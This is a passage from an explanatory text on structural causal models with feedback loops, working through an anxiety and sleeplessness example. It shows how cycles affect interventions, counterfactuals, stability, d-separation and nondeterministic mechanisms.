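If ab = 1, the left-hand side is zero for every X, so there is no solution unless U₁ + aU₂ = 0, in which case there are infinitely many.

To compute do(X=x), we replace the first equation with X=x, which breaks the loop and leaves Y = bx + U₂. This works even if ab = 1. We can also answer counterfactual questions. Let a and b both be 0.5, and suppose someone scores 6 for both anxiety and sleeplessness. Her noise values must both be 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3. If a therapist had lowered her anxiety to 4, her sleeplessness would have been 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5.

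A causal graphical model can't represent this loop. Suppose X and Y were yes-or-no variables and each matched the other with probability 0.9. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities gives 0.81 for each of the two matching combinations and 0.01 for each of the other two. The four values add up to 1.64 instead of 1, so the product isn't a probability distribution.

As Haavelmo showed for equations like these, we also can't work out the effects of interventions from the conditional distributions. In the anxiety example, if a = b = 0.5 and the noise variables are independent and have equal variance, the slope of the best-fitting line for Y given X is (a + b)/(1 + a²) = 0.8. People with one more point of anxiety have 0.8 more points of sleeplessness on average, but raising someone's anxiety by one point adds only 0.5 points of sleeplessness.

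### What a cycle can break

The solution describes a stable state only if the system can settle there. Suppose we hold the noise fixed and keep recomputing X and Y in turn. If ab is between −1 and 1, the values approach the solution. If a and b are both 2 and both noise values are 3, the only solution is X = Y = −3. But if we start from Y = 0, we get X = 3, then Y = 9, then X = 21, and the values keep growing.

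An intervention can also destroy a solution. Let a and b both be 1, and add a treatment W that doctors reduce as anxiety rises:

X := Y + W

Y := X + U₂

W := U₃ − X.

The only solution for anxiety is X = U₂ + U₃. But if we fix the treatment at w, the first two equations require U₂ = −w, which is almost never true, so the model almost never has a solution once the treatment can no longer adjust. A structural model without cycles has exactly one solution for each set of noise values, before and after any intervention.

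D-separation can fail as well. Suppose that the strengths a and b vary from person to person, independently of each other and of the noise. Call them A and B, and let each be either 0 or 0.5. The graph has arrows A→X and B→Y, plus the loop between X and Y. Conditioning on X and Y blocks every path between A and B, so by d-separation they should be independent given X and Y. But solving the equations gives the joint density

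p(a) p(b) p₁(x − ay) p₂(y − bx) |1 − ab|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the noise. The last factor depends on a and b together, so we can't separate it into one part for each. It is 0.75 when both strengths are 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Among people with the same anxiety and sleeplessness, A and B are therefore dependent. If the strengths were the same for everyone, this factor would be a constant and wouldn't create any dependence.

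Stephan Bongers, Patrick Forré, Jonas Peters and Joris Mooij published a general theory of structural models with cycles and hidden variables in 2021. Their models can include variables that depend on themselves. Beckers credits Mooij with pointing out that this lets us write a nondeterministic mechanism as an ordinary equation:

X = X + (1 − I),

where I is 1 if the parents allow the value X and 0 if they don't. Every allowed value solves the equation, because it reduces to X = X. A forbidden value would require X = X + 1, which is impossible. For Beckers's treated patient, both death and recovery are solutions. The equation doesn't give their probabilities, so we would still have to add a distribution over the solutions.
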